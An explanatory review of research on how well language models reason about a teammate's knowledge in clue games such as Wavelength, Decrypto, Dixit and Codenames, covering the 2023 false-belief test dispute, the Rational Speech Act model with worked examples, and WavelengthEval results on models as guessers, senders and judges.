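# How well language models fit clues to a teammate's thinking in cooperative word games

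## What clue games ask of their players

Wavelength, Dixit, Decrypto and Codenames are party games in which one player gives a short clue and another has to work out what it stands for. In a turn of Wavelength, a player might see a scale from hot, at 0, to cold, at 100, with a secret mark at 70, and have to give a clue that leads a teammate to that mark. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Same Wavelength?*, asked people for clues to this mark. Their answers included "coatless", "iced coffee", "refrigerator" and "Colorado mountains". The clue that guided guessers best was "early winter", with an average guess of 76.3. The phrase doesn't specify a number, so the player giving the clue has to judge how a particular teammate will interpret it, given what that teammate knows. Someone from Minnesota may interpret "early winter" differently from someone from Florida.

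That judgement draws on theory of mind, the ability to work out what another agent knows, believes or intends, and to act on it. Working out what Bob believes is first-order theory of mind, and working out what Alice believes Bob believes is second-order. Researchers have begun to have language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play these games to find out how much of this ability they have.

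The player who gives the clue is called the spymaster in Codenames, the encryptor or encoder in Decrypto, and the storyteller in Dixit. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of hints and hidden meanings, uses "sender" for all of them. The sender knows the target, which may be a word, a set of words, a picture, a code or a point on a scale. A guesser has to recover the target from the clue. Both rely on common ground, a term from the psycholinguist Herbert Clark for knowledge that people share and know that they share. A clue from a novel that both teammates have read is still risky if neither knows the other has read it.

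### The rules of the four games

In Wavelength, the target is a point between two opposites, such as "messy food" and "clean food", and the guesser tries to get as close to it as possible. Qiu and colleagues used a version with one sender and one guesser. Ahuja and colleagues used two teams, so opponents also heard the clue and guessed.

In Dixit, each player holds six picture cards. One player, the storyteller, secretly picks a card and gives a clue to it, and every other player contributes a card that might also fit. The storyteller shuffles the cards and lays them out, and the others vote for the one they think is the storyteller's. Under the official rules, Asmodee's *Dixit* (2022), if some but not all players find the storyteller's card, the storyteller and each player who found it score 3 points. If everyone or no one finds it, the storyteller scores nothing and the others score 2 points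 each. The other players also earn a point for each vote the card they contributed receives. The rulebook advises storytellers against clues that are too descriptive, too abstract or too personal.

In Decrypto, two teams each have four keywords, numbered 1 to 4, that the other team cannot see. Every round the sender draws a three-digit code and gives three clues, one per digit. In an example from the rulebook, Scorpion Masqué's *Decrypto* (2019), keyword 1 is "black", 3 is "cocktail" and 4 is "sombrero", so "Long Island Iced Tea", "cactus" and "Batman" stand for 3-4-1. Both teams hear the clues and try to name the code. A wrong guess by the sender's team is a miscommunication, and a correct guess by the opponents is an interception. A team loses after two miscommunications and wins after two interceptions. The sender reveals the code at the end of each round, so opponents build up a list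 of past clues for every hidden keyword. They may not intercept in round one because they don't have this list yet. Clues must rest on public knowledge, so an obscure Croatian poet is allowed but a couple's pet names for each other are not.

Codenames uses 25 words. Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval (2024), in *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models*, give the standard division: nine words for the starting team, eight for the other, seven neutral words and one assassin. Only the two senders know which words are which. On each turn, a sender gives a one-word clue, which may not derive from a word on the board, and the number of the team's words it should cover. The guesser then picks words one at a time, up to one more than that number. Picking a word that is not the team's ends the turn, and picking the assassin loses the game at once. The first team to uncover all its words wins.

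Decrypto and Dixit both call for selective communication, in which the intended guessers understand a clue and the others do not. Under Ahuja and colleagues' strict condition, the sender scores if and only if the players who recover the target are exactly the intended audience. Dixit is looser, since the sender scores whenever some but not all of the other players recover the target. In Codenames the opponents hear the clue too, but they gain little from understanding it. The risk for the sender is that the clue will lead teammates to the wrong words on the board.

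### False-belief stories and the dispute of 2023

The first researchers to look for theory of mind in language models borrowed their tests from child psychology. In the Sally-Anne task, Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child then has to say where Sally will look for it. To answer "in the basket", the child must keep track of Sally's false belief rather than report where the marble is. The unexpected-contents task is similar. The child learns that a crayon box holds sweets, then has to say what someone who has never looked inside will expect to find.

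In February 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford posted the paper that started the argument, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. The March version tested successive OpenAI models on 40 such tasks. The first GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40%, GPT-3.5 solved 90% and GPT-4 solved 95%. Kosinski (2023) suggested that an ability previously thought unique to humans may have emerged as a by-product of better language skills.

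The Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman replied within weeks with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023), which made small changes to Kosinski's stories. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam, who cannot see inside, reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Sam believes the bag holds chocolate, which is right. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the probability was still 95%. When the bag was opaque but Sam could not read, it was 98%. In another version, Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the false label herself, and the probability was still 87%.

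GPT-3.5 did not fail every prompt about the transparent bag. When asked what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating, it favored popcorn. Its error on a variation of a second story is harder to explain away. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves it to a box and leaves too. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a 99% probability, although Mark had moved the cat himself. Ullman suggested that the model may have learned from many Sally-Anne stories that people look for things where they are not.

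Kosinski also made his tests stricter in the November 2023 revision of *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. Each task combined a false-belief story with three matched stories in which the character's belief is true, plus reversed versions of all four. A model had to answer all eight correctly to get credit for the task. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%, which is about the level of six-year-olds.

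Kosinski argued that if models pass theory-of-mind tests, either they have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it. Ullman rejected both conclusions. He argued that a test can be sound for children, whose minds we know a good deal about, and still prove little about a machine that has read vastly more text than any child. He also argued that a high average score should not obscure the failures. Someone who answers a hundred multiplication problems like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised a table. Ullman declined to publish a generator of altered stories because developers could train models on its output without resolving the basic question.

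Later work complicated this picture. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 matched or exceeded human performance on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but was poor at spotting a faux pas. As Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) note in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Strachan and colleagues also gave people altered stories like Ullman's, and people did worse on them too, though much less so than the models. Hu and colleagues concluded that a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to theory of mind, just as it can pass without having it. A reader who doesn't understand what "transparent" implies, for example, will fail the popcorn story however well they understand other minds. Written stories are also flawed because readers can take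 details as hints, and mentioning that Sam reads the label seems to suggest that the label matters.

By 2026 there was little doubt that models could solve the classic theory-of-mind tasks, and researchers had turned to studying how. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, and found components in its middle layers that respond when a representation no longer matches the world. The same pattern appeared in stories about out-of-date photographs, which involve nobody's perspective, and in tasks without natural language. Models may also have some machinery specific to beliefs, but these results make passing the Sally-Anne test weak evidence of reasoning about minds.

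### The case for games

A clue game removes several of these problems. The sender has no list of answers to choose from, and the quality of a clue is measured by how other players respond to it, such as by a distance on a scale, a count of votes or an interception. Memorised answers also help less. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) draws its keywords from a pool of 680, which allows more than 8.8 billion sets of four. A model's training data may well include descriptions of Decrypto, but it is unlikely to include a given set of keywords together with its history of clues.

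Lupu and colleagues also chose Decrypto because players don't need to follow objects from room to room, picture a described scene or do arithmetic. They need only associate words and reason about the other players. If a clue fits none of the keywords well, for example, the guesser can reason that the sender passed over a more obvious clue because the opponents would have caught it. That is a judgement about what the sender believes the opponents believe. The Rational Speech Act model describes this kind of reasoning mathematically. It is a Bayesian account in which speakers choose words by predicting how listeners will interpret them, and listeners reason about that choice.

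Even a game without clues can expose a gap that tests based on stories don't. *Beyond Sally-Anne*, a Google study by Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), gave each of two copies of a model a profession and showed both the same four words. The copies had to pick the same word without communicating. For a baker and a sailor, the words might be "flour", "anchor", "salt" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "salt", which relates to both professions. If the baker knows the sailor's profession but the sailor doesn't know the baker's, both should choose "anchor", because the sailor has no reason to think of anything else and the baker can foresee that. If neither knows the other's profession, both should choose "time", which relates to neither.

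Of fourteen models, only the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came close to 100% in the first two conditions. In the one-sided condition, most of the others reached the sensible answer only 20–30% of the time, typically because the player who knew more didn't account for what the other didn't know. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless prompted to reflect on what its partner knew. Rocca and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to annotate the models' written reasoning and traced most failures to mistakes about who knew what, such as treating private knowledge as common ground. Most of the fourteen were small or medium-sized open models, so the low scores are weak evidence about other leading systems.

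### What goes into a clue, and into a low score

Games have confounds of their own, because a good clue takes several abilities. In an example from the Decrypto rulebook, Alice's team has already used the clue "insect" for keyword 2, and the opponents have written it down. Needing a clue for keyword 2 again, Alice says "Odonata", the scientific name for the order of dragonflies and damselflies. Neither the opponents nor her teammates, Bob and Dave, know the word, so her teammates guess wrong and the team takes a miscommunication token. The team gets the same token whether the fault lies with Bob and Dave's vocabulary or with Alice, who knew the word and misjudged whether they did.

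Both the sender and the guesser therefore need word knowledge, and a model can fail in either role for lack of it. Predicting a teammate is a separate skill. The sender has to know which associations this particular guesser will make, whether or not a dictionary supports them. Predicting an opponent takes the same skill, but the opponent has different information, and a sender may manage one and not the other. If Alice had said "dragonfly", Bob and Dave would very likely have understood, and so would anyone with "insect" in their notes. Ahuja and colleagues found that most of the models' clues in a Dixit-like game were so literal that every player found the card, and few were too obscure. The researchers attributed the low scores to this literalness rather than to trouble with the pictures or the instructions.

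Clue games also require players to follow the rules, and a model's ability to do so can decide its ranking. The organisers of a 2025 contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, analysed 944 submitted agents in *MINDGAMES* (2026) and concluded that the Codenames rankings mixed strategic skill with the ability to avoid illegal moves. Stephenson and colleagues softened the rules for this reason. They let a model that gave an invalid clue try again, up to ten times, whereas the official penalty is to lose the turn and let the opponents uncover a word for free. No clue-giver used up its ten attempts, but guessers occasionally got stuck naming words that were not on the board. The same model could therefore get quite different scores under strict and lenient rules, even if its ability to judge its teammate's thinking stayed the same.

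Codenames also requires players to judge risk. A sender who gives a clue for three words when two would be safe is taking a risk that may be wise if the team is behind but foolish if it is ahead. A team may therefore lose because the sender took a bad risk, even if the sender understood the teammate well.

Some measures distinguish these causes better than others. Lupu and colleagues count miscommunications and interceptions separately, because a win rate would combine clues that were too obscure with clues that were too plain. Even with separate counts, researchers can't tell whether a sender mispredicted the listener (a failure of literal theory of mind) or predicted correctly but still chose a poor clue (a failure of functional theory of mind). To find out, they have to ask the sender for its prediction and compare it with the clue.

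## How a good clue is chosen when opponents are listening

Whether a clue is good depends partly on what the opponents can do once they hear it. In Codenames, they matter mainly because the sender's team has to uncover all its words before they uncover theirs. The sender therefore only has to predict the teammate's thinking. Huynh (2026) points out in *Robust Is Salient* that the assassin's place on the board doesn't change in response to a clue, so a sender can choose clues that avoid it.

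In Decrypto, the opponent also hears the clues and can score an interception whether or not the sender's teammate names the code. The teammate can therefore miss the code on the same turn that the opponent gets it. The sender has to predict how both the teammate, who can see the keywords, and the opponent, who cannot, will interpret the clues.

In Attuned, the two-team version of Wavelength that Ahuja and colleagues built, both teams guess the point on the scale, and the closer guess counts. The clue therefore has to help the teammate more than it helps the opponent. If the mark is at 70, a teammate's guess of 60 beats an opponent's guess of 50, but a guess of 69 loses if the opponent guesses 70.

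Ahuja and colleagues' strict condition for selective communication is S = A, where S is the set of players who recover the target and A is the intended audience, which must include at least one of the other players but not all of them. This is harder to satisfy than Dixit's scoring rule. In a four-player game, three people vote on the storyteller's card, so there are eight possible sets of players who find it. Six of these sets earn the storyteller points under the official rules. If the storyteller has one particular partner in mind, only the set containing that partner alone meets the strict condition.

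The condition allows players to see different things and have different private knowledge. Without such a difference, the sender could succeed only by luck. If all the listeners interpreted every clue the same way, S would always contain everyone or no one. So the sender needs a clue that depends on something the teammate has and the opponent lacks, such as a view of the keywords.

### The Rational Speech Act model

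The Rational Speech Act model can be used to calculate which clue to choose. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) introduced the model for situations with no opponent, and *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) set out its general form. In a clue game, the model's speaker is the sender and its listener is the guesser.

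Goodman and Frank explain the model with three faces. One has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses, and one has neither. A speaker says "My friend has glasses", and the listener knows that the speaker's only other option was "My friend has a hat". People tend to choose the face with glasses and no hat, although the sentence is equally true of the one with both.

The calculation begins with an imaginary *literal listener*, who takes the words at face value. This listener rules out every face that the sentence doesn't fit and divides the probability among the rest, according to how likely each one was beforehand:

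P(target | clue) ∝ fit(clue, target) × P(target)

Here "fit" is 1 if the sentence is true of the face and 0 if it isn't, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If all three faces start out equally likely, the literal listener is certain of one face after hearing "hat" and gives two faces a 50% chance each after hearing "glasses". Clues in word games usually fit their targets by degrees, and *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) notes that the model can handle this too.

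The *speaker* then predicts how the literal listener will interpret each sentence. The utility of a sentence, U, is the logarithm of the probability that this listener gives to the right face, and the speaker chooses each sentence with a probability proportional to exp(λU). λ measures how rational she is. When λ is 0 she chooses at random, and when it is large she almost always chooses the best sentence. When λ is 1, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so she chooses each sentence in proportion to its chance of being understood. If her friend has a hat and glasses, the listener picks the right face with probability 1 after "hat" and 1/2 after "glasses", so she says "hat" two-thirds of the time. If her friend has only glasses, she has to say "glasses".

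The *pragmatic listener* then reasons backwards from the sentence to the speaker's reasons for choosing it, using Bayes' rule:

P(target | clue) ∝ P(speaker gives clue | target) × P(target)

When he hears "glasses", he compares how likely the speaker was to say it in each case. The probability is 1 if the friend has only glasses and 1/3 if the friend has both. He therefore gives the face with only glasses a 75% chance, compared with the literal listener's 50%, because he also considers the sentence the speaker didn't use.

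Frank and Goodman tested the model by showing people sets of shapes and asking them to place bets. One group bet on the word a speaker would use for a given shape, such as "blue" or "circle". Another group heard the word and bet on the shape. A third group bet on the shape knowing only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, which measured how much each shape stood out to begin with. The model's predictions correlated with the speakers' bets at 0.98 and with the listeners' at 0.99. Some of that agreement was easy to get because the model often rules a shape in or out completely. With predictions of 0 and 100 removed, the listeners' correlation was still 0.87.

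### Adding an opponent

In those experiments the speaker had no reason to hide anything. Lupu and colleagues adapted the model to Decrypto by giving the sender a second listener to worry about:

U = b log P(teammate decodes) + e log(1 − P(opponent decodes))

The weights b and e run from 0 to 1 and express how much a miscommunication and an interception would matter on this turn. (In the step before this formula, Lupu and colleagues write the cost of interception with the wrong sign, which would reward interceptions. The combined formula is correct.)

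If b, e and λ are all 1, the logarithms cancel again, and the sender chooses each clue in proportion to

P(teammate decodes) × (1 − P(opponent decodes))

If the two listeners guess independently, this product is the chance that the teammate recovers the target and the opponent doesn't, which is the strict condition S = A.

Suppose a sender is choosing among an obvious clue (A), a subtler one (B), and an obscure one (C). The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

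| Clue | Teammate decodes | Opponent decodes | Product | How often the sender chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.095 | 10% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.600 | 62% |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.270 | 28% |

Clue A would be the best choice if nobody were listening in, but with an eavesdropper it is the worst, ranking below even a clue that the teammate usually fails to understand. Choosing B over A lowers the teammate's chance by 15 percentage points and the opponent's by 65.

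The best choice also depends on the score, even when the sender's beliefs about both listeners stay the same. In Lupu and colleagues' version of Decrypto, one team gives all the clues and wins if it finishes eight turns with at most one miscommunication and at most one interception. If the team reaches the eighth turn with one miscommunication and no interceptions, a first interception can no longer hurt it, so e is 0 and the sender should give clue A. If it instead has one interception and no miscommunications, b is 0 and e is 1, and the sender should give clue C because the opponent is least likely to decode it.

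### How senders end up with obvious clues

Suppose the sender wrongly believes that the opponent has only a 0.30 chance of decoding A. The product for A rises to 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, which exceeds B's 0.600. With λ at 1, the sender now chooses A 43% of the time, and the true chance of an interception rises from 27% to 51%. A perfectly rational sender with the same mistaken belief would do even worse, because they would choose A every time and the opponent would intercept it nine times out of ten.

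Only a large error produces this result, though. The sender ranks A above B only if they estimate the opponent's chance on A at below about 0.37, when it is really 0.90. A sender who estimated it at 0.50 would still rank B first. Lupu and colleagues derive a general expression for the loss from misjudging an opponent. One part of it grows with the mismatch between the clues the sender favors and those they would favor if they understood the opponent correctly. For a perfectly rational sender, an error that leaves the same clue ranked first causes no loss.

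A sender can end up choosing A by underestimating the opponent, but also by overestimating the opponent on all three clues. If the sender believes the opponent will decode each clue with probability 0.95, no clue seems safer than another, and the sender might as well give A, the one the teammate will understand best. Lupu and colleagues saw something similar when they asked models to predict the opponent's guess. Most of the models expected an interception on nearly every turn. If the sender instead overestimated the opponent only on B, and put the probability of decoding it above about 0.66, the sender would favor the obscure clue, C.

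The sender may also predict the opponent perfectly but give the prediction too little weight. With the true probabilities from the table and b at 1, A scores highest if e is below about 0.09. Better predictions wouldn't help a sender that ignores the harm of an interception entirely. Lupu and colleagues think such neglect is common. In their view, models often don't consider that harm at all, so poor predictions of the opponent don't fully explain their clues.

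In other games, the obvious clue is the right one. Huynh studied a task based on *Deception: Murder in Hong Kong*, a party game in which one of the players listening to the clue already knows the answer and wants the others to get it wrong. The sender has nothing to hide from this opponent, but the opponent may argue for whichever wrong answer is most plausible given the clue.

In Huynh's version, there are 100 possible answers, and the sender chooses a clue from three to six options. With no opponent, the best clue makes the listeners most confident of the truth. As the opponent becomes more persuasive, the best clue becomes the one that puts the truth furthest ahead of the strongest rival answer. This changed the best choice in 18.2% of 200,000 candidate puzzles. On all 108 puzzles in the main test, the best defence against a very persuasive opponent was the clue that described the target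 best.

That coincidence made the test hard to interpret, because a model that had thought carefully about the opponent would have made the same choice as one that had just shifted towards the plainest description. Seven language models changed their answers on 30 to 77 of the 108 puzzles when Huynh told them about the opponent, which he did in two different ways. Decrypto usually separates the two explanations, because the plainest description of a keyword tends to be a poor clue once an eavesdropper has some past clues to work from.

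### What the teammate has to work out

The opponent also complicates the guesser's job. In an example from Lupu and colleagues, the keywords are "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane", numbered 1 to 4, and the clues are "fusion", "Zeus" and "pilot". "Zeus" clearly points to thunder and "pilot" to plane, but "fusion" could mean star, because nuclear fusion powers stars, or jazz, because jazz fusion is a style of music. A literal listener would give the codes 1-3-4 and 2-3-4 a 50% chance each.

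A guesser who thinks about the opponent can do better. Suppose the sender has already used "saxophone" and "Miles Davis" for jazz, so the opponent has a good chance of recognizing another jazz clue. The sender believes the opponent would intercept these three clues 60% of the time if the code were 2-3-4, but only 10% of the time if it were 1-3-4, and would therefore be more willing to give them in the second case. With every weight set to 1, the guesser compares 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for star with 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for jazz, and gives star a 69% chance.

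This inference depends on what the sender believes about the opponent, true or not. If the sender has forgotten that "saxophone" is in the opponent's notes, "fusion" is just as likely to mean jazz as before, and a guesser who assumes the sender is being careful will be misled. The guesser therefore needs second-order theory of mind, a belief about what the sender believes about the opponent. The guesser can do without it only when e is 0 and interceptions don't matter.

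The calculation for "fusion" uses Lupu and colleagues' formula for the guesser, which in effect assumes that the sender had equally good clues available for either code. In the example of the three faces, the inference depended entirely on a difference in the available clues, since "hat" fit one face and not the other. A guesser in a real game should consider both how well the clue fits each code and what other clues the sender could have given. If there were many safe, clear clues for star, for instance, an ambiguous clue would be some evidence against star.

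How far people reason in this way is uncertain. Goodman and Frank describe several experiments in which participants did no better than chance when a problem needed more steps than the basic model contains, and a later one in which about 15% of participants showed signs of reasoning more deeply. In both the "fusion" problem and the three faces, the listener thinks about a speaker who is thinking about a listener, so "fusion" doesn't need a longer chain. Decrypto adds a second listener with different information and opposite interests. If that opponent also reasons about why the sender chose a clue, the chain gets longer.

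### What the model takes for granted

The evidence from bets on shapes supports the cooperative part of the model. In 2016, Goodman and Frank listed how cooperative and competitive goals mix in language as an open question. The opponent term follows from the rules of Decrypto and describes what a sender should do to win. It hasn't been tested as an account of what people do, and human players who give good clues may choose them by some quicker method.

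The formula also treats the probabilities as known, but a real sender has to estimate the 0.95 and the 0.25, which is most of the difficulty. It even assumes that the players share the same word meanings, but a teammate who has never heard of nuclear fusion won't connect "fusion" with "star". Lupu and colleagues write that, in their experience of Decrypto, differences like this often cause miscommunications. An extension called uncertain RSA relaxes part of the assumption by having the listener consider several kinds of speaker, with different knowledge or goals, and weigh the interpretations each would suggest. The listener still needs a realistic idea of which kinds of speaker there are. If the sender's clues draw on a cultural background that the guesser thinks unlikely, the guesser will tend to misread them.

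There is a mismatch on the sender's side too, because the sender in the formula plans for a literal teammate, while the actual teammate is supposed to be pragmatic. Researchers can add further levels, with a sender who plans for the pragmatic teammate, a teammate who reasons about that sender, and so on. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) describes how to do this by applying the sender's and teammate's equations in turn. Researchers still have to decide how many levels to include, and the two players may stop at different levels.

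Another assumption is that the sender chooses from a fixed list. Frank and Goodman's participants could be asked to choose between "blue" and "circle", but Decrypto players have to think of their own clues instead of being given A, B and C. Even the 5,696 common nouns that Lupu and colleagues used for their simplest computer players allow about 185 billion sets of three clues, and people can also use names and phrases. Researchers can have a language model propose some clues and use the Rational Speech Act model to rerank them, but if none of the proposed clues is good, understanding the opponent well won't produce a better one.

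Finally, Lupu and colleagues treat each turn as a separate game. The weights b and e reflect the score, but the formula leaves out what the opponent will learn from a clue for later turns. The problem is clearest on the first turn, when the opponent has no past clues and can only guess at random among the 24 possible codes. Every clue then seems equally safe, so the most obvious one scores highest, such as "lightning" for "thunder". The teammate will almost certainly understand it, but the opponent will have it in their notes for the rest of the game.

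## Reading and giving clues when there is no opponent

With no opponent, the sender only has to predict how the teammate will interpret the clue. Qiu and colleagues tested this part of the skill with a set of Wavelength problems called WavelengthEval.

The official Wavelength game has more than 200 pairs of opposites. Qiu and colleagues picked 50 that seemed less subjective, such as "snack" and "meal", and gave each pair two targets, which made 100 problems. They recruited 708 fluent English speakers in the United States. Some of these people wrote five clues per problem, thinking for at least 20 seconds before each, and the researchers added a sixth. Fifteen people then guessed the target from each clue, and the clue that led to the smallest average error became the official one for that problem. Another 25 people guessed from each official clue, for a total of 40 human guesses per clue.

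### Models as guessers

The test covered ten open models from the Llama3, Gemma3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 families, along with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model saw a pair of opposites and a clue, and answered with a multiple of 5. The researchers either asked for the number directly or told the model to reason step by step first. To see the full range of a model's guesses, they recorded the probability it gave each of the 21 possible answers. When they couldn't see the probabilities or the model reasoned first, they collected 32 answers instead.

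The error for each clue was the distance between the average guess and the target. People were off by 8.98 points. Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was off by 9.85 points when it reasoned step by step, and Llama3 70B was off by 8.54. Always answering 50 would give an error of about 25, and the smallest Llama3 model, with 3 billion parameters, did little better than that. The best model in each family typically had a correlation above 0.9 with the average human guess.

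Reasoning step by step made most models more accurate, but adding a calculation based on the Rational Speech Act model did not. One possible reason is that the models were already doing something similar. When Qwen3 32B had to place "soup" between "snack" and "meal", its reasoning covered both a small can eaten on the go and a bowl served with salad and bread, and it answered 60. Qiu and colleagues think the way the models spread probability across answers matters more. The calculation shifts probability between answers, and it can't shift much when a model has already put nearly all of it on one or two numbers.

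People's guesses varied more than the models' did. Qiu and colleagues measured how far, on average, a model's guesses would have to move along the scale to match the spread of human guesses. For Qwen3 32B the distance was about 12 points, even with step-by-step reasoning and the extra calculation. So a model can come close to the average human guess and still fail to reflect how much people differ.

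A sender needs to consider how much listeners' guesses vary as well as their average. Suppose the target is 70 and two clues both draw an average guess of 70, but everyone guesses between 65 and 75 on the first, while half the listeners guess 50 and half guess 90 on the second. A sender who doesn't know which kind of listener the teammate is should give the first clue, but a sender who imagines that all listeners think alike has no reason to prefer it. It is easy to give the second kind of clue by accident. For example, "jeans" might seem long to someone comparing them with other trousers, and less so to someone thinking of all clothing.

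The scoring in WavelengthEval also does not capture this difference. It averages the guesses before measuring the error, so the second clue would get a perfect score even though every listener missed by 20 points.

### Choosing among 32 candidates

As senders, the models had to give a clue of at most five words, without numbers or modifiers such as "very" and "almost". Qwen3 32B was the only model whose clues were tested on people. People's guesses were off by 15.48 points when the model gave a clue directly, 14.23 points when it reasoned step by step, and 8.98 points when the clues came from humans. The model had read human clues almost as accurately as people did, so it was much better at reading clues than at giving them.

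Some of this gap comes from the design of the experiment. The human clue was the best of six that Qiu and colleagues tried on real listeners. An ordinary person's first idea would presumably have done worse than 8.98. Each of the model's clues also got only five human guesses, so each clue's average is noisy.

Qiu and colleagues then had the model do some choosing of its own, with a simulated listener in place of real ones. The method follows the speaker's half of the Rational Speech Act model, but starts from the clues that a language model tends to produce:

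P(clue | target) ∝ P(model gives clue | target) × P(simulated guesser picks target | clue)

One of their problems had a scale from "short" to "long" and a target of 60. Asked directly, Qwen3 32B gave the clue "jeans", which people placed at 84.4 on average. With step-by-step reasoning it gave "poem", which they placed at 19.6. To reweight its clues, the researchers had the model propose 32 candidates. Acting as the guesser, the same model then gave a probability to every point on the scale for each candidate, without being told the target. The researchers multiplied the probability it gave to 60 by the model's original probability of offering that clue, and drew a clue with probability proportional to the product.

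The numbers in this table are made up to show the arithmetic, with three candidates instead of 32.

| Candidate | Model offers it | Simulated guesser picks 60 | Product | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeans | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 24% |
| Poem | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 5% |
| Novella | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 71% |

In the experiment, the method chose "novella" both with and without step-by-step reasoning. People placed "novella" at 49.0, 11 points from the target, while "jeans" had been more than 24 points away. The human clue, "Hollywood movie", was closest, at 59.

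Reweighting doesn't always help. On a scale from "art" to "commerce" with a target of 65, the model's first idea, "advertising", drew an average guess of 64.6. After step-by-step reasoning and reweighting, the clue was "branding", which people placed at 74.5. Reweighting worked better on a scale from "hard to remember" to "easy to remember" with a target of 70. Reweighting the model's direct answers produced "password tip", which people placed at 69.8, closer to the target than the human clue "mindful", at 81.4.

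Over all 100 problems, reweighting reduced the error of human listeners from 15.48 to 11.92 without step-by-step reasoning, and from 14.23 to 11.61 with it. The model generated the candidate clues itself, so it must often have been capable of a better clue than the one it gave first, and part of its weakness as a sender was in choosing among them.

The simulated guesser has the same narrow spread of guesses that the models showed as guessers, which limits how much it can help the sender. If it puts nearly all its probability for a clue on 75, that clue scores almost nothing for a target of 70, even if most people would guess near 70. A clue that it places exactly on the target may easily score best even if real people would disagree about where it belongs.

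### When models judge the clues

Human guesses are slow and expensive to collect, so Qiu and colleagues used Qwen3 32B as the listener in most of their sender tests. They also had Llama3 70B guess from Qwen3 32B's clues, which allows a comparison of three kinds of listener. The figures are errors in points, so lower is better.

| Listener | Direct | Step by step | Direct, reweighted | Step by step, reweighted | Human clues |
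|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.39 | 12.25 | 7.66 | 6.79 | 9.85 |
| Llama3 70B | 15.18 | 12.74 | 9.87 | 8.62 | 8.54 |
| People | 15.48 | 14.23 | 11.92 | 11.61 | 8.98 |

The best reweighted clues had about 31% less error than the human clues when Qwen3 32B was the judge, but about 29% more when people were the judges. With Llama3 70B as the judge, the two were practically equal. An experimenter who used only Qwen3 32B as the judge would have concluded that the model gave better clues than people.

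This happens because reweighting selects the clues that Qwen3 32B predicts it will understand, and Qwen3 32B then grades them. Any odd association that the model has and people lack will help a clue at both stages. Llama3 70B wasn't directly involved in the selection, which may be why its grading was less generous. Its grading was still more generous than people's, perhaps because the two models learned similar associations from similar text.

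Reweighting helped according to all three judges, and all three ranked the four ways of getting clues from the model in the same order. Model judges may therefore be good enough for comparing versions of one system, although Qwen3 32B overstated the improvement. Reweighting cut the error of direct clues by 47% with Qwen3 32B as the judge, but by 23% with people. Comparing a model's clues with human ones, or making any claim about how well a model predicts people, requires human guessers, at least on a sample large enough to check the model judge against. When a model plays with a copy of itself, a high score may show only that the two copies have the same tendencies.

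Judging language and producing it are separate abilities. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested up to 14 models in both roles on the same items. In one German task, a model either chose a word to fill a gap, such as "the" or "a", or judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate. Qwen3-14B was 56 percentage points more accurate at judging than at filling gaps. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most recent models in the test, filled every gap correctly but were 14 and 18 points less accurate as judges.

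Judging an item correctly also did not predict answering it correctly. GPT-4o filled the gap correctly in 64% of the items it had judged correctly, and in all of those it had judged wrongly. None of these tasks involved recovering a target from a clue, so the results are more relevant to using models as judges than to how well they guess. They do suggest that newer models may not show the gap Qiu and colleagues found between reading and giving clues.

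There are other reasons not to generalize from WavelengthEval. Its models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and people never guessed from the strongest models' clues. Every problem was a single turn between strangers, so a sender had to write for an average English-speaking American and never found out whether the clue had worked. In the real game, players can learn from a teammate's mistakes.

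### Clues for people in other games

In Taboo, a player describes a target word without using a list of forbidden words. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, Gemma-3-4B and gpt-oss-20b, on describing words from Italian Taboo cards in up to 30 words. People guessed 30.77% of the targets from these descriptions. They guessed 85% from descriptions other people had written and 95% from spoken ones. The written figure is the fairer comparison, because the speakers could adjust their descriptions as they spoke. Only eight people took part, and they saw different cards in the two halves of the study, but these problems are unlikely to account for a gap of more than 50 percentage points.

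People guessed 38.10% of the targets when the researchers let the model write freely and blocked forbidden words as they came up, compared with 23.44% when they only listed the forbidden words in the prompt. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model given a list of words to avoid becomes too cautious and says too little, while one that is blocked mid-sentence has to find a precise paraphrase. Some of the difference may instead be because blocking also made gpt-oss-20b more likely to use the target word itself.

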